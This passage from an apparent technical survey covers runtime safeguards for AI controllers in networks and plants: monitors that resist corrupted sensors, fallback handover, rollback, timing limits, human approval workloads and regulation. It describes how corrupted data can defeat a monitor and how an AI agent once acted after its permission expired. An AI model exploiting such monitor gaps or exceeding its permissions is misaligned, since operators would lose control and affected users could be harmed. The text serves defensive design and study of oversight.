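Researchers had already proved this condition for recovering the whole state of a system. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024) also use it in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* and point out that it covers ordinary sensor failures as well as attacks. Al-Eryani applies it to the switch between an AI controller and a fallback. That switch needs only the part of the state that determines whether the system is safe.

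To state the condition exactly, let *x* be the state of the system, *u* the action and *y* the measurements:

*x*(next) = *Ax* + *Bu* + *w*

*y* = *Cx* + *v* + *a*

Here *w* is an outside disturbance, *v* is measurement noise, and *a* is the corruption, which is nonzero on at most *q* channels. The matrix *H* picks out the quantities that matter for safety, and the system is safe while every entry of *Hx* stays within a fixed limit. The condition is that, whichever 2*q* channels are removed, any difference *z* between two states that never shows up in the remaining channels must satisfy *Hz* = 0, which means it doesn't affect safety.

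Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise or delay, this condition is sufficient and necessary for a monitor that takes over only after the safety-relevant state has passed the trigger. If the condition is not met, corrupted data can defeat such a monitor. The proof of necessity assumes that the AI controller can drive the system into the states that the measurements fail to reveal.

As with Black-Box Simplex, the guarantee would be of little use if the safeguard could meet it by always overruling the AI controller, so the condition covers only monitors that do not intervene when the system is operating safely.

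The number of corrupt channels a safeguard can tolerate also depends on what counts as safe. Al-Eryani simulated a ring of six cells with six phone-based channels and two counters inside the base stations. The safeguard could tolerate one corrupt channel if the load limit applied to every cell, two if it applied to a single cell, and three if it applied only to the total. But a limit on the total would not prevent one cell from being overloaded while its neighbours are quiet, so being easier to guarantee is not a good enough reason to choose it.

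### The value of a few trusted measurements

So far, we have assumed that any channel might be corrupt. In practice, an operator may have good reason to trust some of them. For example, a phone cannot forge a counter that the base station computes from its own activity. Al-Eryani calculated how many corrupt channels the ring could tolerate with and without trusted channels.

| Counters in base stations | Tolerable number if any channel may be corrupt | Tolerable number if only phone-based channels may be corrupt |
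|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three trusted counters, the tolerable number rises from two to six, which is every phone-based channel in the network. Three counters can determine the state on their own, so the safeguard could ignore the phones. Two cannot, and trusting them does not raise the tolerable number. A fourth and fifth do not increase the figure in the last column, but they would be useful if a counter failed.

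The position of the counters also matters. Two counters in neighbouring cells allowed two corrupt channels, but two on opposite sides of the ring allowed only one. Al-Eryani warns that another network could give the opposite result, so engineers have to calculate the best positions for each network.

These results come from a single-author preprint that simulates a linear network of six cells in a ring. Real mobile networks are nonlinear, so the numbers will not carry over to them. The proof also assumes that the same channels stay corrupt throughout. The general point is more solid because it follows from the algebra. A small set of trusted measurements can be more useful than any number of doubtful ones if the trusted set determines the safety-relevant state.

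The calculation can also be too optimistic. When Al-Eryani fitted the model to simulated data instead of using the true equations, an error of about 0.14% raised the calculated tolerance from one channel to three. In the fitted model, states that the measurements could not distinguish appeared to differ very slightly. He therefore recommends ignoring differences below a stated minimum, which brought the calculated tolerance back to one.

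### Acting on every state that fits the data

When the measurements leave several states possible, the safeguard can list every state that fits the data and hand control to the fallback if any of them lies beyond the trigger. Without noise, the true state is always on the list, so the safeguard cannot miss a dangerous one.

Al-Eryani compared this rule with others in a simulation with too many corrupt channels. The safe limit was a deviation of 1.

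| Rule | Fallback takes over | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one possible state, in the worst case the wrong one | Never | 52.9 |
| Take over as soon as the data are ambiguous | Step 5 | 0.23 |
| Take over if any possible state is beyond the trigger | Step 13 | 0.58 |
| Use an ordinary least-squares fit | Step 14 | 0.77 |

Acting on all the possible states kept the system safe and let the AI controller run eight steps longer than the most cautious rule did. The least-squares fit also stayed within the limit, so this single run does not show that acting on all the possible states is better in practice, but the least-squares fit has no guarantee. The guarantee for acting on all the possible states requires projecting the estimate forward to the present, because the estimate uses past measurements. When Al-Eryani left out this projection, the deviation reached 18.5.

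The drawback is that corrupt data can make a dangerous state look possible, and the fallback then takes over even when the system is fine. Noise makes this more likely by widening the range of possible states. Al-Eryani shows that this range is at most 2*v*/γ, where *v* is here the largest total noise over the period measured, and γ measures how clearly safety-relevant differences show up after the loss of any 2*q* channels. In his example, γ is 0.913, the AI controller should be free to run up to a deviation of 0.2, and the trigger is at 0.3. Noise of 0.03 gives a range of 0.07, which fits into the gap of 0.1. Noise of 0.1 gives a range of 0.22, which exceeds the gap, so the safeguard may interrupt safe operation.

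A gate can use the same principle to correct an action. Tan and colleagues require the action to satisfy the barrier condition for every plausible state. The method in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) selects the action that meets this requirement and differs least from the one originally proposed.

In the earlier load example, one meter showed a deviation of 0.4 when the true value was 0.7. Suppose a second meter shows 0.7, and the gate cannot determine which is correct. The AI controller proposes +0.1. This would be safe at 0.4, but at 0.7 the fallback could recover only if the action were −0.09 or lower. The gate therefore sends −0.09. The deviation becomes 0.39 if the first meter is right and 0.75 if the second is, and the fallback can recover from either.

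Sometimes no action works for every plausible state. If the meters showed 0.7 and −0.7, the system would need a push of at least 0.09, downward if the state is 0.7 and upward if it is −0.7. Handing control to the fallback would not solve this, because the correct direction for its push also depends on which state is real.

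## What happens after an action is blocked

Blocking an action stops one command, but the equipment keeps running. In the load example, the deviation grows by a fifth at each step if nobody acts. If it starts at 0.6 and the gate blocks the AI controller's proposal without sending a replacement, the deviation rises to 0.72, then to 0.86, and passes the limit of 1 on the third step. The fallback could still have recovered the load after the first step, but not after the second.

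After blocking an action, the safeguard must do something else instead. It can keep the last setting, stop the AI altogether, hand over to a fallback controller or return the system to an earlier configuration.

### Keeping the last setting, or stopping the AI

Keeping the last setting works for equipment that doesn't change on its own. For example, if the gate rejects a 3 dB increase, the amplifier keeps its present gain. The weak channel stays weak, but the other channels don't get worse.

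Repeating the last setting fails if the system drifts or if that setting is itself the problem. In the load example, the last setting could be a push of +0.1 that the AI applied at a deviation of 0.54. Repeating it takes the deviation to 0.75, then to almost exactly 1, then to 1.3.

Stopping the AI makes sense when it keeps proposing bad actions, for instance because an attacker controls it. But something else then has to do its work, because a car, for example, is still moving when its controller shuts down. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore treats a safe stop as a form of recovery, which takes more than blocking the current action. It recommends that designers report which states count as stopped, how much control the backup has, how long the backup may take to respond and which sensors it depends on.

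### Handing over to a fallback

A fallback controller keeps the system under active control. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) applies this to robots working near their physical limits. The method calculates a "tube" around a reference path, which is a set of states from which a trusted recovery controller is certain to make the robot converge on the path. As in Simplex, the proof covers only the recovery controller. The evaluation used quadrotor flight.

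A fallback can still start too late or cause a new problem. *RISK* (2026), a method for auditing industrial control systems, separates these two failures. A recovery is infeasible if it never finishes, or if the system breaks the limit the recovery is meant to protect before it finishes. It is unsafe if it breaks some other limit on the way. For example, a fallback might cool an overheating tank by adding cold water. The recovery is infeasible if the tank passes its temperature limit before the water cools it, and unsafe if the tank overflows.

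The fallback may also need more authority than the AI it replaces. If the fallback in the load example could push by only 0.1, as the AI can, it could not hold a deviation above 0.5, and the trigger would have to drop from 0.54 to 0.33.

In a network, a fallback's authority depends mostly on its permissions. Smith and Palin's gate lets an AI agent take at most five actions an hour. If the fallback's commands counted toward the same quota, the AI could use it up and leave the fallback unable to act. The fallback needs its own quota, and perhaps permission to change equipment that the AI isn't allowed to change. But a fallback with more authority can do more damage when it takes over by mistake.

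### Returning to an earlier configuration

Rollback means restoring settings that worked before. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) describes its use in O-RAN, an open architecture for mobile networks in which several control applications can run at once. When two applications conflict, the network may roll back a configuration after it detects a drop in performance, but customers may already have noticed the drop by then.

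A rollback restores the old settings, which may no longer suit the network. If the AI moves traffic from link A to link B and a digger then cuts link A, a rollback would send the traffic back to a dead link. The rollback command also has to reach the equipment, which may be impossible if the bad change has cut off the management network.

Even a successful rollback restores only the settings, and doesn't reconnect dropped calls or put a spilled chemical back in its tank. For such effects, engineers need compensation, a new action that counteracts the first. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) examined 38 software packages for running AI agents and found only two with anything similar. Both only cleaned up their own records when a later step failed. The packages mostly use human approval and isolation to try to prevent harmful effects, or restore local files.

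*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) distinguishes reversible from irreversible harm. Reversible harm is controllable only if the average time to detect a problem plus the time to react is shorter than the time the system takes to escape its limits. According to the paper, control at run time cannot help with irreversible harm. A safeguard therefore needs to check an irreversible action fully before it runs, because the fallback cannot repair the result.

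### What delay does to the trigger

The trigger of 0.54 assumed that the safeguard sees the current state. If it sees the state one step late, the AI can act twice before the fallback responds. Two worst-case actions take a deviation of *x* to

1.2(1.2*x* + 0.1) + 0.1 = 1.44*x* + 0.22

This must not exceed 0.75, so the trigger falls to about 0.37. Longer delays lower it further.

| Steps late | Highest workable trigger |
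|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.002 |
| 5 | None |

With a delay of five steps, the AI could raise the load from zero to a point beyond recovery before the fallback acted, so no trigger would be low enough to prevent this.

Careful estimation can cause delay. Al-Eryani's method for resisting corrupt sensors uses several measurements to estimate the state at the time of the first one. With five measurements, the estimate is four steps old, which would leave the AI almost no freedom in the load example. Projecting the estimate to the present restores much of this freedom, but the projection depends on the model and misses recent outside disturbances.

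Nigam and Talcott (2023), in *Technical-Report*, separate two timing questions: whether the safeguard samples the system often enough, and whether recovery finishes within a fixed time. They generate proofs for both automatically.

Another approach gives each state an expiry time, which is how long the system would stay recoverable under worst-case actions. For example, at a deviation of 0.2 the load stays recoverable through three such actions, but at 0.5 through only one. In *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026), the fallback takes over once one sampling interval or less remains. Engineers must show in advance that the fallback can handle every state where it might take over. The proof also assumes an instantaneous switch, so engineers would have to subtract any real switching time from the remaining time.

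A safeguard can also act earlier by predicting further ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared prediction horizons of one to eight steps. With one or two steps, the safeguard reacted too late, so it called the fallback often and still failed to keep the mission achievable. In runs without faults, the rate of false rejections rose from 1% with one step to 11% with six, then fell to 2% with eight. That fall may be due to chance, because the reported success rates are all close to multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs.

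### Which checks fit into the time available

O-RAN's near-real-time controller works in loops of about 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and a slower controller handles longer loops. The safeguard gets only part of this time. *SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the loop also has to collect the state, send messages, wait for a decision, carry it out and observe the result.

Li and colleagues compared fixed rules with five AI models on questions about access policy. The rules took less than a millisecond. None of the models answered any of the 81 cases within 100 milliseconds. Within one second, two of them answered every case and the other three answered 73 to 89%. The table lists these times with those of the checks described earlier. The tasks and computers differ, so only the rough sizes of the numbers can be compared.

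| Check | Reported time | Shortest loop it could suit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules on an access policy | Under 1 ms | 10 ms |
| Recoverability check on the delivery robot | 4.13 ms at worst | 10 ms, with little to spare |
| One AI model on an access policy | 0.33–0.92 s (medians) | 1 s or more |
| He and Yu's panel of reviewers | 1.45–4.12 s (medians) | Several seconds |
| CrossCheck's validation of inputs | About 10 s | Minutes |

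Response times measured on single requests can be misleading because requests may have to queue. Li and colleagues tested a decision that took half a second, with a limit of ten seconds for the whole change. All 300 isolated requests met the limit. They then sent about five requests a second to a system that could decide only one at a time. Requests arrived 2.5 times as fast as the system could handle them. None met the limit, and the median result took almost four minutes. A fault that sets off many alarms at once could overload a gate in the same way.

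Published claims about speed rarely include this kind of evidence. Of the 139 groups of papers that Li and colleagues reviewed, 50 claimed that a decision method fits a control loop or time limit, and only four of those supported it with matching measurements. The other methods may still be fast enough.

The safeguard also needs a rule for checks that time out. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026) blocks high-risk actions when this happens and may allow lower-risk ones with a log entry and an alert. After repeated timeouts, the whole system enters a restricted mode. Blocking alone is not enough for a drifting system, so a timeout should also trigger the fallback.

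### Acknowledged commands and verified results

A router that acknowledges a command has accepted new settings, but traffic may not follow them yet. Li and colleagues measured this delay on a ring of eight software routers. They counted a change as verified only when traffic took the required route and the round-trip time was within its limit. A half-second decision made up 92% of the time to acknowledgement but only 47% of the time to a verified result, which implies that the network took roughly another half second to settle after acknowledging the command. When they moved or added running programs in a small computing cluster, the delay was closer to 1.7 seconds.

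A safeguard that treats the acknowledgement of a command as its result may approve the next action while the last one is still taking effect. It should wait for independent evidence that the action worked and check that the evidence relates to that action. In six of 203 radio network records that Li and colleagues reanalysed, the first change in the measurements came before the acknowledgement, so a change after a command doesn't prove that the command caused it.

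Missing acknowledgements are harder to handle. If the safeguard sends "raise the gain by 1 dB" and receives no acknowledgement, resending it may raise the gain by 2 dB in total. "Set the gain to 18 dB" is safe to repeat because a second copy changes nothing.

### Approvals that go out of date

In October 2025, an outdated check disrupted a large part of Amazon's cloud in Northern Virginia. No AI was involved, but an AI controller's commands could fail in the same way. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to software that manages network addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

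One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, applied the plans. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in place.

On the night of 19 October, one Enactor ran unusually slowly. It had passed its check, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main regional address, a second Enactor had already applied a much newer plan. The slow Enactor overwrote that plan with its old one. The second Enactor was just starting a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including this one, which was now in use. This removed every address for the service in that region at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time.

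The deletion also left the records in a state that stopped all three Enactors from applying another plan. The Enactors ran independently in separate zones, but they all depended on the same records, so having three of them did not help. Engineers identified the source after 50 minutes and restored the address records by 2:25 a.m.

The slow Enactor's check was correct when it ran. To prevent the error, the system would have had to compare the plans again in the same operation as the write. He and Yu's design follows the same principle by tying each approval to a numbered version of the system's state. A rule against deleting a plan in use would have been a useful second barrier. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections.

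Permission to act can also expire during a delay. In one test in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026), a service carried out an AI agent's action after the agent's permission had expired, because the service did not check the permission at the moment of execution.

An approval can even go out of date after the action has run. Suppose the gate lets the AI shut down a link because a second link works, and the second link fails an hour later. Belter and Głąbowski propose storing the assumptions behind each accepted decision and watching for changes that undermine them. The safeguard could then turn the first link back on. Their paper offers an initial architecture and formal model, and leaves experiments to future work.

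### Handing control back

After the fallback has steadied the system, the safeguard needs a rule for returning control to the AI. If the same threshold is used for switching to the fallback and back to the AI, control can alternate rapidly. In the load example, suppose the AI always applies −0.07, which is slightly too weak, and the only threshold is 0.54. Starting from 0.52, the deviation goes to 0.554 under the AI, 0.515 under the fallback, 0.548 under the AI and 0.507 under the fallback, so control switches at every step.

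A separate, lower threshold for returning control to the AI prevents this. If the AI may return only below 0.2, the fallback keeps control for six steps and hands over a load well away from the limit. The drawback is that the AI spends longer without control.

Two thresholds help when a measurement hovers near a limit, but not when it swings all the way from bad to good, as health checks did later in the Amazon outage. Newly started servers joined the load balancers, which distribute traffic, before their network settings had arrived. Health checks failed, passed and failed again, and each change removed healthy equipment from service or put it back. The extra work slowed the checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers turned this failover off at 9:36 a.m. and back on at 2:09 p.m.

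A minimum waiting time, or a rule requiring several successful checks in a row, would suit such a case better. AWS limits how much capacity one load balancer can remove when failed checks cause a failover, so that a mistaken fallback can't do too much damage.

Bringing everything back at once can also overload the system. When DynamoDB came back, the software that manages Amazon's physical servers tried to renew its connections to all of them. There were so many that connections timed out before the work was finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and the connections were back by 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database.

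### An AI and its safeguard on one computer

In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) tested on two physical machines the whole cycle of taking control from the AI and giving it back. They ran the AI and its safeguard on one computer, separated by a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine ran the neural network on Linux. The other ran the monitor and the fallback, and only it could command the motors. The safeguard could keep working if the neural network crashed or an attacker took over its virtual machine.

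The first machine was a pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The monitor calculated an instability index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the estimated set of recoverable states. The fallback took over when the index reached 1 and returned control when it fell to 0.1. When someone gave the pendulum a strong push, the neural network drove it toward instability, the fallback steadied it, and the network resumed control. The monitor also counted a late answer from the network as a fault.

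The controller had 4 milliseconds for each step, and the slowest of 10,000 measured steps took 3.98. Partly because time was so short, Nesti and colleagues left out a prediction of the next state, although a full guarantee needs one. In the load example, this would be like setting the trigger at 0.75 instead of 0.54. They relied on a cautious estimate of the recoverable set and report that the omission never caused a failure in their experiments. They still advise other designers to include the prediction.

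The second machine was a rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor course, using a laser scanner to measure distances ten times a second. As the rover approached an obstacle, the safeguard limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safeguard ordered a stop within 100 milliseconds. In a simulated attack, they doubled the speeds the neural network requested. The safeguard reduced the speed near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

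These demonstrations did not measure how often the safeguard fails, and three of the seven researchers have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor. The isolation did not give the safeguard an independent view. The AI steered by distances that the safeguard's part of the computer calculated from the laser scanner the safeguard also used, so a scanner fault could have misled both.

The pendulum's neural network resumes control automatically. This is reasonable after a push from outside, but if the network itself caused the problem, resuming would repeat it. After the rover's safety stop, a human operator has to acknowledge it before the AI can drive again.

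## What the operator is asked to decide

After the rover's safety stop, the operator's decision is easy because the rover is stationary and can wait. Other decisions come up while the system is still changing and the AI controller's action is on hold. The operator then has limited time to judge the action, often with other cases waiting.

### Which actions go to a person

In Ciena's design, the gate can ask for human confirmation if a decision is ambiguous, could affect a mission-critical service or has legal implications. Ambiguity is the easiest to detect, because the gate can compare two diagnoses. To recognize a critical service, the gate needs an up-to-date list of the connections that carry one. To recognize a legal problem, it needs rules written in advance, for example that a customer's data may not leave the country. The telemetry would not show that a faster route through a neighbouring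 country breaks a contract.

Smith and Palin sort actions into three levels of risk. Clearing a counter is low risk. Switching an interface on or off is medium risk because the disruption is temporary. Changing a routing cost is high risk. By default, the AI agent may carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions that the operator has enabled. For high-risk actions, it opens a ticket and waits for approval.

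These levels depend on the type of action, not on what the equipment carries. An agent with permission to switch interfaces could shut down a hospital's only link without approval, unless someone had listed that interface as protected. But a small change to the routing cost of an idle link would need approval. Sharma's score, which gives extra weight to the service's importance, would probably handle both cases better.

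The agent must also call a person when its repairs fail. By default, it does so after three attempts at the same fault, after any automatic rollback, or when it reaches its hourly limit on actions with faults still unresolved. The software also sends a person any answer from the AI that it cannot parse. The agent may not try the same repair again until an operator re-enables it, or until the fault clears and returns. Otherwise, a stream of notifications about one failed repair could hide a new fault.

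### What the screen has to show

Smith and Palin require each request to describe the problem, the actions already taken, the AI's analysis, the recommended next steps, the state of the device and the urgency. Their list leaves out the independent view of the system and the exact time left to decide.

The earlier amplifier example shows why the operator needs both views. If the screen shows only the AI's diagnosis, adding 3 dB looks sensible. If it also shows that every other channel in the fibre has normal power, the operator can see that the fault is probably in one transmitter. The screen should also show the age of each reading and how the change is expected to affect the other channels.

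*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a control-room screen for a simulated chemical plant. A learned controller calculates an exact setting for a valve or pump, and the screen shows it only if it lies within a range from a second, probabilistic model. Otherwise, the operator sees the range and the written procedure. This keeps operators from giving too much attention to a precise but doubtful number, but it also hides from them that the controller calculated a setting outside the range.

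Ong and colleagues describe screens for a related program that predicts faults and recommends repairs. In one example, the program predicts that a connection will lose its signal within two to four days. It assigns 90% confidence to dirty connectors as the cause and 10% to mismatched equipment, and lists the repair steps for each in order. A chart shows the measurements behind the prediction. The chart is probably more useful than the percentages, because the operator can check whether the measurements support the diagnosis.

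An operator who can only accept or reject one proposal may accept a mediocre one because there is no alternative. GridOptions, a tool used in a power transmission company's control room, offers several plans for preventing overloaded lines during the next 24 hours. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) classifies this as full human control with AI assistance, since the operator makes the decision. It also says such tools are still at an early stage in grid control rooms.

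### If nobody answers

If Smith and Palin's agent cannot reach a person through any channel, it stops making changes and only monitors. They reason that nobody could step in if a repair went wrong. When the agent can reach someone but needs approval, it waits, and the draft sets no deadline. Waiting without a deadline is reasonable for a router that will keep its settings overnight, but not for a system that drifts in the meantime.

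Suppose each step in the load example takes a minute, and the gate holds the AI's action while the operator decides. The fallback can recover the load only from 0.75 or less.

| Deviation when the gate asks | After 1 minute | After 2 minutes | After 5 minutes | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 1.49 | 1 minute |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 5 minutes |

An operator who needs three minutes can answer in time from 0.3 but not from 0.6. The countdown on the screen should end when the fallback has to take over, which is before the load reaches its limit.

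The safeguard can also run the fallback first and prompt the operator afterwards. If the fallback takes over at 0.6, the deviation falls to 0.49 after three minutes, so the situation doesn't get worse while the operator decides. The gate should then check the proposal again, because the deviation has changed.

### Approval, veto or review afterwards

The most important difference between the forms of oversight is what happens when the operator does not respond. If an action needs approval, it does not run. If the operator has a veto, the action runs when the time limit expires. With review afterwards, the action has already run, and the operator can only reverse it or prevent a repeat.

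A sensible choice depends on how soon the action has to run and whether anyone can undo it.

| Time available | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a few seconds | Automatic checks, then review afterwards | Automatic checks against limits that people approved in advance |
| Minutes | Veto within a time limit | Approval, with the fallback in control meanwhile |
| Hours or days | Veto, or approval for a critical service | Approval |

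A veto saves work because the operator can ignore good proposals. However, the safeguard cannot distinguish an operator who agrees from one who is away or never received the message. It should therefore start the countdown only after someone on duty has opened the case. If the notification system fails, all proposals subject to veto should require approval instead.

Reviewing actions afterwards works best when there are few of them. Under Smith and Palin's default limit of five actions an hour, an operator who checks once per eight-hour shift could find up to 40 changes to undo. A controller that acts once a minute could have made 480. Some later changes may depend on earlier ones, so the operator may not be able to reverse a bad change on its own.

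### The alarm arithmetic

Suppose an AI controller proposes 10,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. An automatic check catches nine of these and wrongly flags 2% of the 9,990 harmless ones, about 200. The operator therefore receives about 209 cases a day, of which only nine, or about 4%, are harmful. Reviewing them at three minutes each takes almost ten and a half hours, and one harmful action still runs without anyone seeing it.

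The assumed 2% is not especially pessimistic, since the fixed rules in He and Yu's test wrongly rejected about the same share of safe changes.

The next table keeps the nine correct catches and varies only the share of harmless actions that the check flags.

| Harmless actions flagged | Cases a day | Harmful share | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 509 | 1.8% | 25 hours |
| 2% | 209 | 4.3% | 10.5 hours |
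| 0.5% | 59 | 15% | 3 hours |
| 0.1% | 19 | 47% | 1 hour |

A check that caught all ten harmful actions but still flagged 2% of the rest would barely change the operator's work. The operator would have 210 cases to review, of which just under 5% would be harmful. Engineers have to reduce the false alarms to make the list manageable.

Daily totals also don't show the busiest hours. If a cable cut causes half of the day's 209 cases within one hour, that hour produces more than five hours of work. The operator must then either fall behind or spend less than 40 seconds on each case.

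If the gate blocked all 209 actions without asking anyone, it would stop nine of the ten harmful ones. An operator cannot stop more than that and may approve a harmful action by mistake, but can also release up to 200 harmless actions. This matters if one of them would restore a hospital's connection, but much less if the action would only save a little energy, because the gate could block it and let the AI propose something else. Engineers can shorten the operator's list considerably by including only actions that would be a serious loss if blocked.

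An operator can also be right about 96% of the time by approving every case on the list without reading any of them, but this would let all nine harmful actions through.

### How well people supervise automation

Few recent experiments have tested people with AI support in a realistic control room. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, asked 92 volunteers to run a simulated formaldehyde plant and analysed the results of 87. The volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, not working operators, and their mean age was 25.

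The first of four groups had ordinary alarms and paper procedures. The second also had a filter that removed less important alarms. The third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the filter, on-screen procedures and an AI adviser. The adviser detected faults early, explained their likely consequences and gave a short list of steps for the current situation.

Each volunteer faced three faults. In two, the pressure in a tank began to fall and there were few alarms. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms and threatened to overheat the reactor. The volunteer could not repair the fault from the control room and had to keep the reactor running safely for 18 minutes until a field worker could fix it.

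With the two simpler faults, volunteers who had the AI adviser reacted and recovered faster than those who had the same tools without it. The adviser helped least in the alarm flood, when the volunteers had the most to do. The only clear difference there was that the group with the adviser acknowledged more alarms.

The alarm filter showed nearly the opposite pattern. It made little difference with the simpler faults, but in the flood it helped volunteers keep the reactor under control for longer, and fewer of them let the reactor reach the highest temperature alarm. Their control settings were less accurate, though. The comparison involved 31 statistical tests, so one or two differences would probably look significant by chance. The result for time under control (*p* = 0.002) is more convincing than the one for temperature alarms (*p* = 0.034).

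*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* appears to use two groups from the same experiment, so it is not separate evidence. It adds questionnaires and eye tracking. People with the AI adviser reported less workload but less awareness of the situation, and they looked more at the AI's suggestions than at the procedures. Final plant outcomes were about the same in both groups.

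The two papers differ on overall performance. Amazu and colleagues found it better with the AI for the two simpler faults, while in the other analysis it was better without the AI. That analysis averages all three faults and reports no significance tests for the differences between groups, so the finding of faster reactions is more reliable.

Neither paper shows whether operators can catch a bad proposal, which is their main task in a safeguard. The experiment by Amazu and colleagues treated the AI's suggested settings as optimal, so volunteers generally did well to follow them. Its sessions lasted 15 to 18 minutes, too short to show how an operator takes over after months of watching a reliable controller, or how much manual skill remains by then. The researchers describe the danger that automation leaves operators out of touch with the plant until an alarm suddenly requires them to act,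 but their experiment does not measure it.

More evidence on wrong advice comes from other fields. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made decisions about teaching, sometimes with an incorrect suggestion from an AI. When they saw only the AI's answer and it was wrong, even the tutors were wrong in 66% of cases, compared with about 76% for the lay participants. People who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

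These percentages may not carry over to control rooms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of studies on how people rely on AI, criticizes the field's dependence on lay users and paid online workers. About a third of the studies it examined used a simulated AI.

Explaining the AI's reasoning may make the problem worse. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people relied too heavily on AI when the task was harder or the explanation more elaborate. In the teaching experiment, tutors had no significant advantage over lay participants when the AI gave only its reasoning. A short display of measurements that contradict the AI's proposal may help more than a long argument for it, though none of these studies tested that in a control room.

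*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes regular reviews to stop operators from approving everything. The software would record every case it handled alone, and people would have to review some of those cases. The paper gives no test results for this proposal.

At the rates in the alarm example, random reviews would rarely find a harmful action that the check missed. Each day, one of the 9,791 actions that the check does not flag is harmful. An operator who reviewed 20 of them at random would find a harmful one about once every 16 months. Engineers could learn more by adding a few harmful test proposals to the operator's list and blocking them from running even if the operator approves them. The share that the operator rejects would show how much protection the review provides, and the tests would give the operator some practice.

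AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic control, may eventually provide better evidence. By September 2025, the project had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. That report includes no results from operators.

### What official texts ask for

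On 3 December 2025, NSA (2025) announced joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is not legally binding.

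CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. If an AI only makes recommendations, owners can use their existing procedure for approving changes. If it acts directly, the agencies warn that a problem can escalate before the operator notices it. They therefore recommend safety thresholds and alternative sensors that trigger human intervention, and a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems.

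Several recommendations address the operator's limits. Owners should know how many false alarms to expect for each true one, as calculated in the alarm example. Staff should keep their manual skills and practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. The guidance also recommends asking for explanations of the AI's decisions, but leaves open whether current explanation methods are good enough for industrial equipment.

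The EU's AI Act is binding, and its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, reject or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. A button that only switches off the AI would not safely stop equipment such as the drifting load.

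High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses. For AI built into products covered by their own EU safety laws, they now apply from 2 August 2028.

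Article 14 sets no limit on how many cases one person may have to judge. A company could install a stop button, train its staff about over-reliance and still give one operator 209 cases a day. Whether that counts as effective oversight would depend on evidence that the operator can recognize the nine harmful cases among them.

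## Retraining the AI from the safeguard's own interventions

In the alarm example, the automatic check flags 209 of the AI controller's 10,000 daily actions, but only nine of those 209 are harmful. If engineers used every flag as a training example of what to avoid, the AI would mostly learn to avoid harmless actions.

### What an intervention shows

An intervention shows that the safeguard rejected one action in one state, but it seldom shows which action would have been best. In the load example, at a deviation of 0.6, the gate rejects a push of +0.1. The AI could have chosen any value from −0.1 to +0.03, and the rejection doesn't show which of those values is best. The fallback's push of −0.15 isn't an example for the AI to copy either, because the AI isn't allowed to push that hard.

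The main mistake may have come before the rejected action. Above a deviation of 0.5, the load grows by more than the AI can subtract, so at 0.6 its strongest correction still leaves 0.62. The AI should have acted earlier. Reinforcement learning can trace a penalty back to earlier steps, but only if the record includes them.

A useful record of an intervention has at least five fields.

| Field | Load example |
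|---|---|
| State | Deviation of 0.6 |
| Proposed action | +0.1 |
| Executed action | −0.15, from the fallback |
| Reason | The proposal would have led to 0.82, and the limit is 0.75 |
| Outcome | Deviation of 0.57 |

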